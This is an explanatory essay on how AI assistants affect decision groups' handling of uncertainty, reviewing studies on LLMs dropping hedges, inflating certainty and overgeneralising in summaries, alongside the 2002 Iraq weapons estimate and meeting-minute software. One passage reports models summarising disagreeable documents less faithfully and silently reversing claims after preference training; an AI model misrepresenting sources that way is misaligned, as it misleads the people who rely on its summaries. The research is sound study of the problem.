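# Do AI Assistants Make Organizational Decision Groups Better or Worse at Holding Uncertainty?

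## What it means for a group to hold uncertainty

Boards, committees and project teams rarely see the evidence behind their decisions first-hand. They work from papers that other people have prepared, such as sales forecasts, summaries of consultants' studies, risk registers and meeting minutes. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions, now draft many of these papers, and some groups also let a model take part in the discussion.

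Most of the evidence is uncertain to some degree. Forecasts have ranges around them, experts disagree, and a trial may cover forty customers out of a million. A group holds uncertainty when its members keep in view the range of outcomes and the disagreement that the evidence supports until they decide, and then decide in a way that fits them. This has little to do with how anxious the members are, since a board can worry for three hours and still lose sight of the range.

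### Four checks

Anyone with access to the group's papers can check much of this. The easiest place to start is with hedges, the words and phrases that weaken commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "cannot be excluded". Hedges in the evidence should survive into the papers that the group reads. If an engineer wrote that a weld may crack in hard frost, and the board paper states that it will crack or doesn't mention the weld, somebody dropped the hedge. A reader can find this out by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about welding.

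Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Assessing calibration requires a record of many forecasts. A single event provides almost no evidence, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either result.

Disagreement should also stay visible. If two of five specialists expect a product to fail certification, the group should know this and their reasons. A paper that offers "the expert view" hides the split, and so does a meeting in which the doubters go quiet. Consensus, meaning that all members give the same final answer, doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

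Finally, the decision should respond to the uncertainty, for example with a test before the full launch, a reserve in the budget or a fallback supplier. A group can check this by asking whether it would have made the same choice if its papers had contained no doubts. If so, the reason may be that every plausible outcome favours that option, or that nobody took the doubts into account.

### Expressed certainty, calibration and truth

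Suppose a purchasing manager writes that a supplier "may" miss a delivery date of 1 March. A colleague tidies the note for the project board, and it now reads "Delivery: 1 March". The edit has raised the note's expressed certainty, which is how certain the wording makes a claim sound. A change like this in a rewrite that should have preserved the meaning is a certainty distortion.

Suppose the parts do arrive on 1 March. The tidied note turned out to be true, but it was still a distortion, because the manager had grounds for doubt that the board never heard. The board therefore lost the chance to order spare stock while there was time. Calibration is a separate matter, and it can be judged only over many orders, not from the March delivery alone. A manager who gives each of twenty orders a 30% chance of arriving late is well calibrated if six of them do.

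Boards that grade their papers by how things turned out will tend to mix these up. This board would probably praise the tidier note.

### Uncertainty absorption

People who drop hedges often have a decent reason. *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986) observes, in a chapter written with Richard Daft, that one member of an organization hardly ever gets the information, makes the decision and carries it out alone. Somebody has to pass the information on, and passing on all of it would undo the benefit of dividing the work.

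In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) named the usual solution "uncertainty absorption", which means passing on conclusions drawn from evidence instead of the evidence itself. The idea has lasted. Anderson and Lemken (2019) suggest that one could date the birth of organization science to the book, and note that the 1993 edition left its main text unchanged.

A credit grade spares a bank's lending committee the considerable work of reading the borrower's accounts, which most members could not interpret anyway. But the committee cannot tell from the grade alone how many years of accounts the analyst had, whether the auditor raised questions, or how close the borrower came to the next grade down. Because the committee cannot work out how uncertain the analyst was, the analyst has in practice made part of the lending decision.

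Uncertainty grows when one conclusion rests on another. If each of three inferences in a row is 80% likely to be right when the one before it is right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A reader who sees only the last inference and its 80% can't tell that the whole chain has only about an even chance of holding.

*Crush Your Uncertainty*, a forum post, makes the reasonable counterargument that no reasoner with limited capacity can carry every leftover doubt forward. Chip designers, for example, have to treat transistors as infallible logic gates. If transistors were too unreliable for that, the designers would first add error correction and then treat the result as certain. This seems right for transistors, because the engineers deal with the errors before they stop thinking about them. But it is a poor defence of the purchasing manager's colleague, who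 made the delivery date sound more certain without phoning the supplier.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, while Congress debated military action against Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies completed the classified estimate in about three weeks and printed it on 1 October. Three days later, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the two documents with each other and with the underlying intelligence reporting, so readers can trace the hedges from the reporting to the estimate to the white paper.

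Uncertainty was first lost in the analysis, before any public statement. Analysts regarded the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible indicator of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they assessed that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. From this they largely drew their assessment that Iraq had renewed production and held as much as 500 metric tons of chemical agent. The estimate gave readers the final conclusion without explaining the inferences that led to it. The Senate Intelligence Committee called this process "layering", which is uncertainty absorption repeated at each step. Supervision was a weak safeguard because managers who approve intelligence papers often do not review the raw reports behind them.

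More of the uncertainty was lost between the body of the estimate and its opening summary, the "key judgments", which stated without qualification that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst later told committee staff that this sentence should have included one of the caveats from the body. An analyst from the State Department's intelligence bureau pointed out that many readers don't read past the key judgments.

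The classified version was already a poor baseline. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* (July 2004) described the classified conclusions as carefully qualified, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or lacked support in it.

The white paper then removed much of the qualification that remained. These are some of the differences that the Senate Intelligence Committee set side by side:

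| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 metric tons, possibly as much as 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
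| Purpose of a small drone | "Probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", with an Air Force dissent in a footnote | The same purpose, as the view of "most analysts"; no footnote |

The white paper lacked "we judge" for a minor reason. Work on it had begun in May 2002, before anyone had settled whose name would go on it, so the senior officer in charge advised the drafter to avoid "we" because readers would not know who "we" were. When his staff later decided to reuse the estimate's key judgments, they took out "we judge" and "we assess", which also removed the uncertainty. He told committee staff that his reasons were purely stylistic, and that he thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear enough that everything below it was an assessment.

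A style rule need not have this effect. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once but still expressed doubt with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". In 2002, the sentence on the stockpile kept "probably" but dropped the admission of how little the analysts knew. It also replaced a fivefold range with "a few hundred", which is close to a single figure.

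The white paper represented disagreement about as badly. The Energy Department, which employed the government's nuclear experts, thought that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably not for its nuclear programme. The white paper attributed this view only to "some" specialists. Officials did not name the department because publicly identifying a dissenting agency might have given Iraq a plausible cover story. But even the classified text overstated the agreement, because its phrase "most agencies" counted two agencies that collect intelligence and do not analyse it from all sources. The four that do were split two against two.

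Accounts differ on whether the changes were innocent. The white paper also added the phrase "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to the end of a sentence on biological agents. A Senate Intelligence Committee aide told the Los Angeles Times that the officials responsible could not explain who had put it there. The committee's vice chairman, Senator Rockefeller, said the changes all made the danger look greater, which one would not expect from random copy-editing. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments on these weapons. But the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that a July 2002 draft of the white paper is older than the estimate it supposedly summarised. To the group, this suggests that the public case for war came before the analysis. Comparing the texts shows that the hedges and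 dissents were dropped, but it cannot establish the motive.

PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) noted that nobody had found the alleged weapons by the time the Senate report came out. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the wording of the claims for going further than the evidence, and deliberately left aside whether the claims were accurate. Its criticism would stand even if inspectors had later found the weapons.

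All of this happened without any AI. People condensed a long document, merged it with another and adjusted the style for a new audience. These are three of the most common things people now ask a language model to do.

### Why more hedging is not always better

Adding hedges to group papers is not enough, because a hedge may not show how confident the group is. Restoring "we judge" to the sentence about the biological weapons programme would tell the reader that it is a judgment, but not whether the analysts would have given it 60% or 95%. Sherman Kent, a founder of intelligence analysis whom the Senate Intelligence Committee quotes, wanted estimates to show "what varying degrees of certitude lie behind each key statement". A hedge can also suggest error in only one direction. The estimate said that analysts were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, which left readers to imagine that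 the rest was bigger, but it did not raise the possibility that the programmes were dormant.

In the supplier example, suppose a late delivery would stop production and lose the company £100,000, and £10,000 of spare stock would prevent that loss. On average, the stock pays for itself if the chance of a late delivery is above 10% (£10,000 divided by £100,000). The board should therefore buy it if the chance is 30%, when the expected loss is £30,000, but not if the chance is 5%, when the expected loss is £5,000. Saying that the delivery "may" be late fits both cases. It is more honest than "Delivery: 1 March", but it doesn't give the board enough information to decide whether to buy the stock.

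How confident a group must be before acting depends on the action. *Steps Towards Programs that Manage Uncertainty* (2013), a paper on planning by computer, gives a medical example. A strong suspicion of angina is enough for a doctor to prescribe drugs that widen the blood vessels, but it may not justify a coronary angiogram, which costs far more. Similarly, a group can often take the cheaper step now and use what it learns to decide whether to take the more expensive one.

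Delay can also do harm. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes research that uses the example of transport nurses, who gather data on critically ill children and condense them into a short numerical summary for the doctors who decide on a transfer to a specialist hospital. The doctors may accept a transfer prematurely if the summary looks too certain, and lifesaving care may come late if it looks too uncertain.

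### Where an AI assistant enters

A group can use an AI assistant at almost any point between gathering evidence and making a decision. Early on, the assistant can summarise source documents or rewrite them for the board, and researchers have begun to measure how many hedges it drops in doing so. It may also write the minutes and status reports, which become evidence at the next meeting. An error in the minutes is a problem because members tend to trust the record of their own discussion.

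In other cases the assistant produces the estimate. When a team asks it for the probability that a project will overrun, the model's calibration matters as much as any human forecaster's. Researchers score it with measures such as the Brier score for probabilities and coverage for ranges. Someone, or the model, may then replace the number with a word like "likely", which a later reader may interpret as a different number.

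Members also consult an assistant on their own, often just before the meeting. The main danger then is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Fluent prose and precise figures make this danger worse. Research described by Cambridge Judge Business School uses the term "artificial certainty" for the illusion that a complex future will unfold in a knowable way. It argues that AI has widened the gap between how certain a forecast looks and how certain it can be.

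A model can facilitate the meeting and might draw out facts that only one member knows. Some organizations may replace part of the human discussion with a panel of models. Specialists who present model output choose how much of its uncertainty to pass on, and whoever designs the final slide or dashboard chooses how much of that to show.

These uses don't have to make matters worse. An assistant that drops a caveat from a summary can also, if asked, list every caveat in a 200-page report or mark each sentence in a board paper that is worded more confidently than its source. Senate staff compared the Iraq papers with their sources in this way, but their review began only in June 2003, after the invasion, and took about a year.

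## What happens to hedges when a model summarises or rewrites a document

Researchers can't rerun the editing of the Iraq white paper, but they can have a language model rewrite hundreds of texts and count how often the result sounds more or less certain than the original. The fullest count so far is in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which had five models reword single sentences and compared each result with its source.

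### Scoring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues define the certainty difference as the certainty of the rewrite minus the certainty of the source. If the source scores 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the rewrite scores 0.9, the difference is +0.5. A positive difference is inflation and a negative one is deflation. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a difference in either direction. A model that inflated half its sentences and deflated the other half would have a distortion rate of 100%, but its average difference could be zero.

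Scoring one sentence on its own was difficult. Older classifiers trained on human ratings gave almost everything a high score. One rated a finding that "suggested" something at 0.997 and an edited version with "strongly support" at 0.999. The team therefore dropped separate scores and asked a model, GPT-5.4 mini, which of two texts stated its main finding more confidently, on a scale from "clearly A" through "no clear difference" to "clearly B". The model was not told which text was the original, and it compared each pair twice, with the order reversed. If it chose a different text each time, the pair counted as a tie.

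To check the judge, 129 people made the same kind of comparison on texts from a set of 240 pairs. They often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human view, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore a better guide to how readers in general interpret a sentence than one random reader is, though this is a modest standard. In an earlier trial, the judge reported a difference in 13 out of 100 pairs that were roughly equal in certainty, so a distortion rate in the low teens could be largely noise.

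### Single sentences

The test material was 397 findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for sounding uncertain. The models paraphrased each finding, and also rewrote it as a New York Times journalist might. They paraphrased the X-ray sentences too, and simplified them for patients. Distortion rates ranged from 12.5% to 75.3%:

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
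|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Some changes are obvious when the two versions are side by side. Gemini changed one paper's suggestion that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time to a statement that it "is strongest". Most changes were slighter. When the team counted only the pairs the judge called clearly different, distortion in the news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%.

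Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it, for both findings and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on findings, with a ratio of 0.9, but inflated X-ray sentences three times as often as it deflated them. Llama 3.3 was even on findings but deflated X-ray sentences more often than it inflated them, with a ratio of 0.6. Deflation also does harm, because a board that reads "may crack" where the engineer wrote "will crack" might put off a repair it needs. Models can also make a writer's position more neutral. In a user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), extensive use of a model produced nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question.

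Models inflated the certainty of hedged sentences most often. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano inflated between 50% and 75% of the least certain quarter of the findings, while the same models deflated only 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter. Sentences near either extreme of certainty have little room to become more extreme, but this limit should roughly cancel out between two groups of equal size.

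On news rewriting, larger models distorted less in some families but not in others. Distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models, but not between GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%) and the full GPT-5.4 (46.1%). The direction of distortion did change between the two GPT models. The full GPT-5.4 inflated 15.1% of the findings, so about two thirds of its distortions made the text sound less certain. On X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference.

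Differences in the prompts probably explain some of the gap between findings and X-ray sentences. The prompt for paraphrasing findings instructed the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, and a model that follows this rule has to replace even "may". The prompt for X-ray sentences had no such rule. Belem and colleagues offer another explanation, that models have seen many general scientific claims in training and may slip into familiar phrasing, whereas one patient's X-ray is new to them. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

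### Rewriting a rewrite

A claim in an organization may go from an analyst's report to a department's summary and then to a board paper. To imitate such a chain, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own previous output, up to five times, and compared every version with the original.

Nearly all the distortion of research findings came in the first round of paraphrasing, but inflation of X-ray sentences kept growing. Between the first round and the fifth, the share of X-ray sentences inflated rose by 13 to 20 percentage points across the models, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose from 20% to 40%. Deflation hardly changed. In one chain of paraphrases, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Somebody who compared each version only with the previous one might well have approved every change.

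The X-ray reports contained about three times as many hedging words per 100 words as the findings (4.84 against 1.54), so the models had more hedges to remove. This difference is consistent with the result but doesn't prove what caused it. The chain is also artificial, since in an office different people and models would handle each stage, with different instructions. Nobody has yet run the same chain with human writers.

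### Hedges in clinical summaries

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, followed individual hedges through longer documents. They built a collection of 1,200 clinical documents, drawn from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, and extracted 9,184 cue-target pairs. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia". Each cue belongs to one of five levels:

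- certain absent ("no evidence of")
- probable ("likely")
- possible ("may represent")
- indeterminate ("unclear")
- not asserted, where the condition is only something to check ("rule out")

Three models then wrote a short handoff summary of each document for the next clinician, and separately rewrote it in plain language for the patient. With ordinary instructions, the rewrites mentioned between 33% and 55% of the targets. When they mentioned a target, they kept its hedge at the original level in 34% to 46% of cases, and dropped the hedge and stated the condition as fact in 38% to 45%. They expressed more doubt than the original in about 2% of cases or fewer.

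Claude Haiku 4.5's handoff summaries kept 55% of the targets and preserved the level of certainty for 43% of those, so about 24% of the original pairs reached the next clinician intact. Leaving out a condition is often fine because a handoff note is supposed to be short, but turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" is not. The usual quality scores don't detect this change. All of the outputs scored between 82% and 87% on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning.

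The figure of two in five needs care, however. Over a third of the pairs (3,233 of 9,184) are "certain absent", so they express no doubt. Losing the "no" from "no pneumonia" would be a serious error, but a different one from losing a hedge. Du and colleagues do not break the results down by level. Their four outcomes for retained targets (same level, flat assertion, partly more certain, more hedged) also cover only 84% to 92% of those targets, depending on the model and the task, which leaves the rest without an outcome.

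The matching is also a problem. Rules, rather than people, extracted the pairs, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds found that 82% of a sample were correct, so nearly one pair in five may have had a wrong target or cue from the start. If the scoring of the rewrites also depends on the lists of cue phrases, it could easily misclassify plain language. "You do not have pneumonia" contains none of the nine listed phrases for absence, so it could count as a flat assertion of pneumonia. Hedges that the rules miss would also count as lost, so the true rate of hedge loss is probably lower than two in five, though it's hard to say by how much.

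### Why the two medical results differ

Belem and colleagues also tested whole X-ray reports, and there only 2% to 5% of the sentences changed in certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in both studies. It distorted 3.4% of the sentences in one and turned more than 40% of the retained targets into flat assertions in the other, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap. The tests themselves differ in almost every respect:

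| | Belem and colleagues, whole reports | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The findings section of a chest X-ray report, usually a few sentences | Six types of clinical text, about 570 words on average |
| Task | Paraphrase or simplify the whole section | Write a short handoff summary, or rewrite for patients |
| What counts as one item | Every sentence that has a counterpart in the rewrite | Every hedged or negated condition that the rewrite mentions |
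| Scoring | An AI judge compares the two wordings | Rules match conditions and cue phrases |
| Result | 2% to 5% changed in certainty | 38% to 45% became flat assertions |

Whether the error rate is calculated over all sentences or only over hedges probably matters most. Most sentences in an X-ray report are plain statements such as "The right lung is clear", which leave little to distort. If one sentence in ten contains a hedge, and a model distorts 40% of the hedges and nothing else, its error rate is 40% over hedges but 4% over all sentences.

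The single-sentence test, where the models inflated 25% to 30% of the uncertain X-ray sentences, is a closer comparison. That is still below the figure from Du and colleagues, as would be expected if their rules miss some hedges and summarising removes or weakens more hedges than rewording does. For a group that wants to know what happens to the doubtful statements in its papers, somewhere between 25% and 40% is a better guide than 2% to 5%. The 2% to 5% figure has also been checked less well, because nobody has compared the judge's decisions on whole documents with human ones.

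When the models paraphrased research abstracts or summarised them in a sentence, they distorted 15% to 25% of the claims. They overstated claims 3 to 11 times as often as they understated them. This bias towards overstatement was stronger than the same models showed on single findings.

### Claims that grow broader

A summary can keep every "may" and still claim too much if it drops whom a result applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested this in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, before either of the studies on hedges. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: using a generic statement, which describes a whole category without a quantity (such as "parental warmth is protective"), changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

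One trial concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

When simply asked to summarise a medical abstract, Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusion in 71% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. None of the three Claude models produced conclusions that differed significantly in breadth from those in the original abstracts. The newer models in the sample mostly did worse than the older ones.

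Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest that experts write for doctors. The odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is not quite the same as "five times as likely". If 30% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the models' figure would be about 68%.

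### Are people any better?

That comparison held the models to a demanding standard, because Journal Watch writers are specialists writing for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee say that university press offices, which have reasons to hype, might do worse. The comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but not Claude, whose models had stayed closest to the originals. The result therefore shows that some popular models were less careful than expert medical writers, but gives little evidence of how they compare with whoever usually summarises reports for a board.

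In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch questions whether the broader claims are errors at all. Grawitch argues that readers want a summary to tell them what a study means, and that scientists generalise far more freely in their discussion sections than in their abstracts. Counting every departure from the abstract's wording as a fault therefore treats reasonable inferences as errors along with exaggerations. This is a fair point, particularly about tense, because a board loses little when "did not increase" becomes "does not increase". It may lose a lot, though, when a summary drops "over 26 weeks".

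However, abstracts may be less cautious than the argument assumes. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a model to rate the strength of claims in different parts of research papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the main claim tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A summary that goes further than such an abstract is even less cautious than the discussion.

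In *Generics in science communication*, a follow-up by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), laypeople judged generic statements to be more general and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. Most board members are laypeople on most of the research they read about, so an expert's "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may sound broader to them than the expert intended.

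The research findings that Belem and colleagues used came with sentences from real news stories about the same findings. The AI judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of those sentences, which is the nearest thing to a human baseline for hedges, and in 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites.

This comparison is uncontrolled, because the journalists were writing articles with their own editors and aims, and perhaps more context, while the models had one sentence and an instruction to rewrite it. The selection of findings may also make the journalists look more faithful than they were. The comparison used only findings whose news version earlier raters had scored at least 4 out of 5 for matching the original, which could have excluded the loosest human rewrites. Settling the question would require giving people and models the same sentences and instructions.

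### Why models lose hedges

Science journalism tends to favour confident language, and a model that has learned from it may reproduce that language. In the news rewrites, Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find" and distorted less. Genre might explain some of the extra distortion in news, but it can't explain why plain paraphrases, which involve no journalism, still changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings.

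Compression is another possible reason that hedges disappear, since they take up words and a sentence usually still makes sense without them. Shorter rewrites did inflate more often, but length does not explain all of the inflation. News rewriting still raised the rate after Belem and colleagues adjusted for length, and several models inflated roughly half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

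Models normally pick each word with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When Belem and colleagues set it to zero, distortion increased, mostly through inflation. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries at temperature zero had 76% lower odds of a broadened conclusion, and they recommend that setting. The two studies measured different things on different models, so organizations don't yet have a good reason to prefer either zero or a higher temperature.

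Models also don't seem to inflate claims simply because they agree with them. Belem and colleagues asked each model how much it supported each finding, and found almost no relation between the answers and the changes in certainty. But strong disagreement can make summaries less faithful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim fitted the model's beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised the documents it disagreed with 32 percentage points less often than those that fitted its beliefs. The gap was close to zero on subjects where the models had no firm view. The two results are compatible if, as seems likely, ordinary research findings seldom contradict a model's firm beliefs.

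Of the possible causes, preference training is the hardest to confirm or rule out. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose the more confident-sounding answer, the model learns to sound confident. Belem and colleagues cite research that found human preference data penalises expressions of uncertainty, but the tasks in that research involved answering questions, not rewriting.

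Zahraei and colleagues compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. In one large open model, Tulu 3 70B, preference training widened the gap between agreeable and disagreeable documents from 4 to 31 percentage points. On safety-related documents, the share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without flagging the change rose from 6% to 47%. This shows that preference training can make a model less faithful to a document. But these documents made confident claims that the model rejected, and nobody has yet tracked ordinary hedges across the stages of training in the same way.

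Models can usually recognise a hedge. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level 78% of the time. But when it summarised or rewrote text under ordinary instructions, it kept the right level for less than half of the conditions it mentioned.

### Asking a model to keep the hedges

Even if a model can recognise hedges, asking it to keep them may reduce distortion without eliminating it. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts in turn: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. Only the instruction about certainty removed the upward bias, making inflation and deflation about equally common.

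That is more useful to someone who reads hundreds of summaries and cares about the average than to a committee considering a single paper. Four in ten rewrites still sounded either more certain or less certain than the source, and the committee would not know whether its own rewrite was one of them or, if so, in which direction it had shifted.

The clinical prompts did somewhat better. Du and colleagues told the models to use only information from the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. For handoff summaries, the share of retained targets that kept their level rose from between 43% and 46% to between 56% and 62.5%. Flat assertions fell to between 24% and 29%, and the summaries mentioned more of the conditions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of all pairs kept intact rose from about 24% to about 42%. Some of this gain may come from more literal summaries, which are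 easier for the rules to match. Rewrites for patients improved less, keeping the level in at most 48% of cases.

A general request for accuracy can make summaries less accurate. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broadened conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. They speculate that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, but they did not test this. The practical lesson is to specify what the model should preserve. In the X-ray experiment, the prompt for simplifying sentences told models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, which may explain why four of the five models distorted sentences less often when simplifying them than when only paraphrasing them.

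### Business documents and newer models

None of this evidence comes from board papers. The closest test, *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large US companies and 297 transcripts of investor calls. Models summarised each document to about 4% of its length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's outlook was good, neutral or bad.

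With a simple prompt, reading the summary of a filing instead of the original changed the model's verdict in 31.5% of cases. Some of that is noise, because the verdict also changed in 7% of cases when the same model reread the original. The summaries tended to keep the headline results and drop what qualified them. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back into summaries that had changed the verdict, 37% of the verdicts returned to the original, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts.

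Asking the model to keep the comparisons and qualifiers needed to interpret each point cut the rate of changed verdicts for filings from 31.5% to 21.2%, without increasing the number of bullet points. For investor calls, whose summaries had already kept more of the context, the rate fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%. A more elaborate method, in which an agent checked two competing summaries against the source and picked one, cut the rate for filings to 19.5%.

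These figures describe decisions by AI models, and nobody knows whether human directors would have changed their minds as often. The qualifying facts also include much besides hedges, such as comparisons with the previous year. Still, the test gives some idea of how a summary with no false statements can change a decision.

Other recent business tests measure whether claims are true. For example, *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) checked 77,272 claims in memos by four AI agents and found that the evidence contradicted fewer than 2% of each agent's claims. A memo could lose every hedge and still do well on that test if its claims were correct. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) is more relevant here because it found that research agents frequently wrote conclusions that were simpler or stronger than the sources they cited, though it covers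 research reports in general rather than company papers.

There appears to be no published test that follows hedges from business documents into AI-written papers for a human decision group, nor any test on the newest models. The most recent models in the sentence tests are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and developers have released stronger ones since. The past trend is a poor guide to how these would do, because Peters and Chin-Yee found newer models mostly worse than older ones, while Grawitch, in a small informal test on a single article, did not reliably get the same broadening from ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

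## Meeting notes and status reports

A written report usually states doubts in full sentences, but people in a meeting express them by saying "I suppose so", trailing off or asking to come back to something later. Whoever writes the minutes has to work out what they meant. When a language model writes the minutes, its interpretation may be the only account absent members see.

### How software turns a meeting into minutes

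The first step is speech recognition, which turns the recording into a transcript and labels the speakers. Mistakes at this step carry over into every later step. In one example from *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting software, a system assigned a task to "Ryan", although nobody by that name was in the meeting. The system named the right person once it had samples of the participants' voices and a list of the team's jargon.

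For the later steps, *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes all the prompts for its system, FRAME. A model extracts separate facts from the transcript, an average of about 103 per meeting. It labels each one as a decision, an action, an insight or context, and scores its importance from 1 to 10, with decisions at the top of the scale. FRAME keeps about 40% of the facts and arranges the most important ones in an outline with headings such as "Key Decisions" and "Next Steps". It then writes up the outline in 150 to 200 words, compared with the 6,000 or 7,000 words of a typical original meeting.

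FRAME can drop or mislabel a tentative remark at several points. The extraction prompt includes an instruction to skip unclear and ambiguous content, and Kirstein and colleagues describe using examples to filter out hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...". A remark that passes this filter must take one of the four labels, none of which is "open question". The outline prompt covers who made each decision, why, and with what expected impact, but it has no heading for matters the meeting left unsettled. FRAME does give each fact a "certainty score", but this measures the model's confidence in its own labelling, not how sure the speaker was.

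Most people who miss a meeting want to know what the others decided, so these choices are understandable. FRAME's summaries also scored two or three points lower for invented content, on a five-point severity scale, than summaries from a single prompt to the same model. But Kirstein and colleagues did not measure how often the summaries reported a tentative remark as a decision.

One of their examples suggests that the problem is real. They summarised the same design meeting for a new remote control with different cut-offs for importance. The remote "will be encased in durable hard plastic" in the summary with a low cut-off, but will have "a spongy material for improved durability and comfort" in the one with a high cut-off. The team may have wanted both or may only have talked about them, and somebody who receives one of these summaries can't tell which and has no reason to ask.

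Software can keep track of questions that a meeting leaves open. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stands in for an absent participant and records decisions, open questions and each person's position separately. The system uses this record to choose when to speak, but a minute-taking system could store the same information.

### From "maybe" to "decision"

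Suppose a project team is discussing when to switch to a new payroll system. The remarks in this table are invented, and so are both versions of the minutes:

| Remark in the meeting | Hasty minutes | Careful minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Amira suggests, "Maybe we could switch in March, if the tests are clean." | Decision: switch to the new system in March. | Proposal: switch in March if the tests are clean. |
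| Ben replies, "March might work, but I'd want a full trial run first." | (nothing) | Ben wants a full trial run first. |
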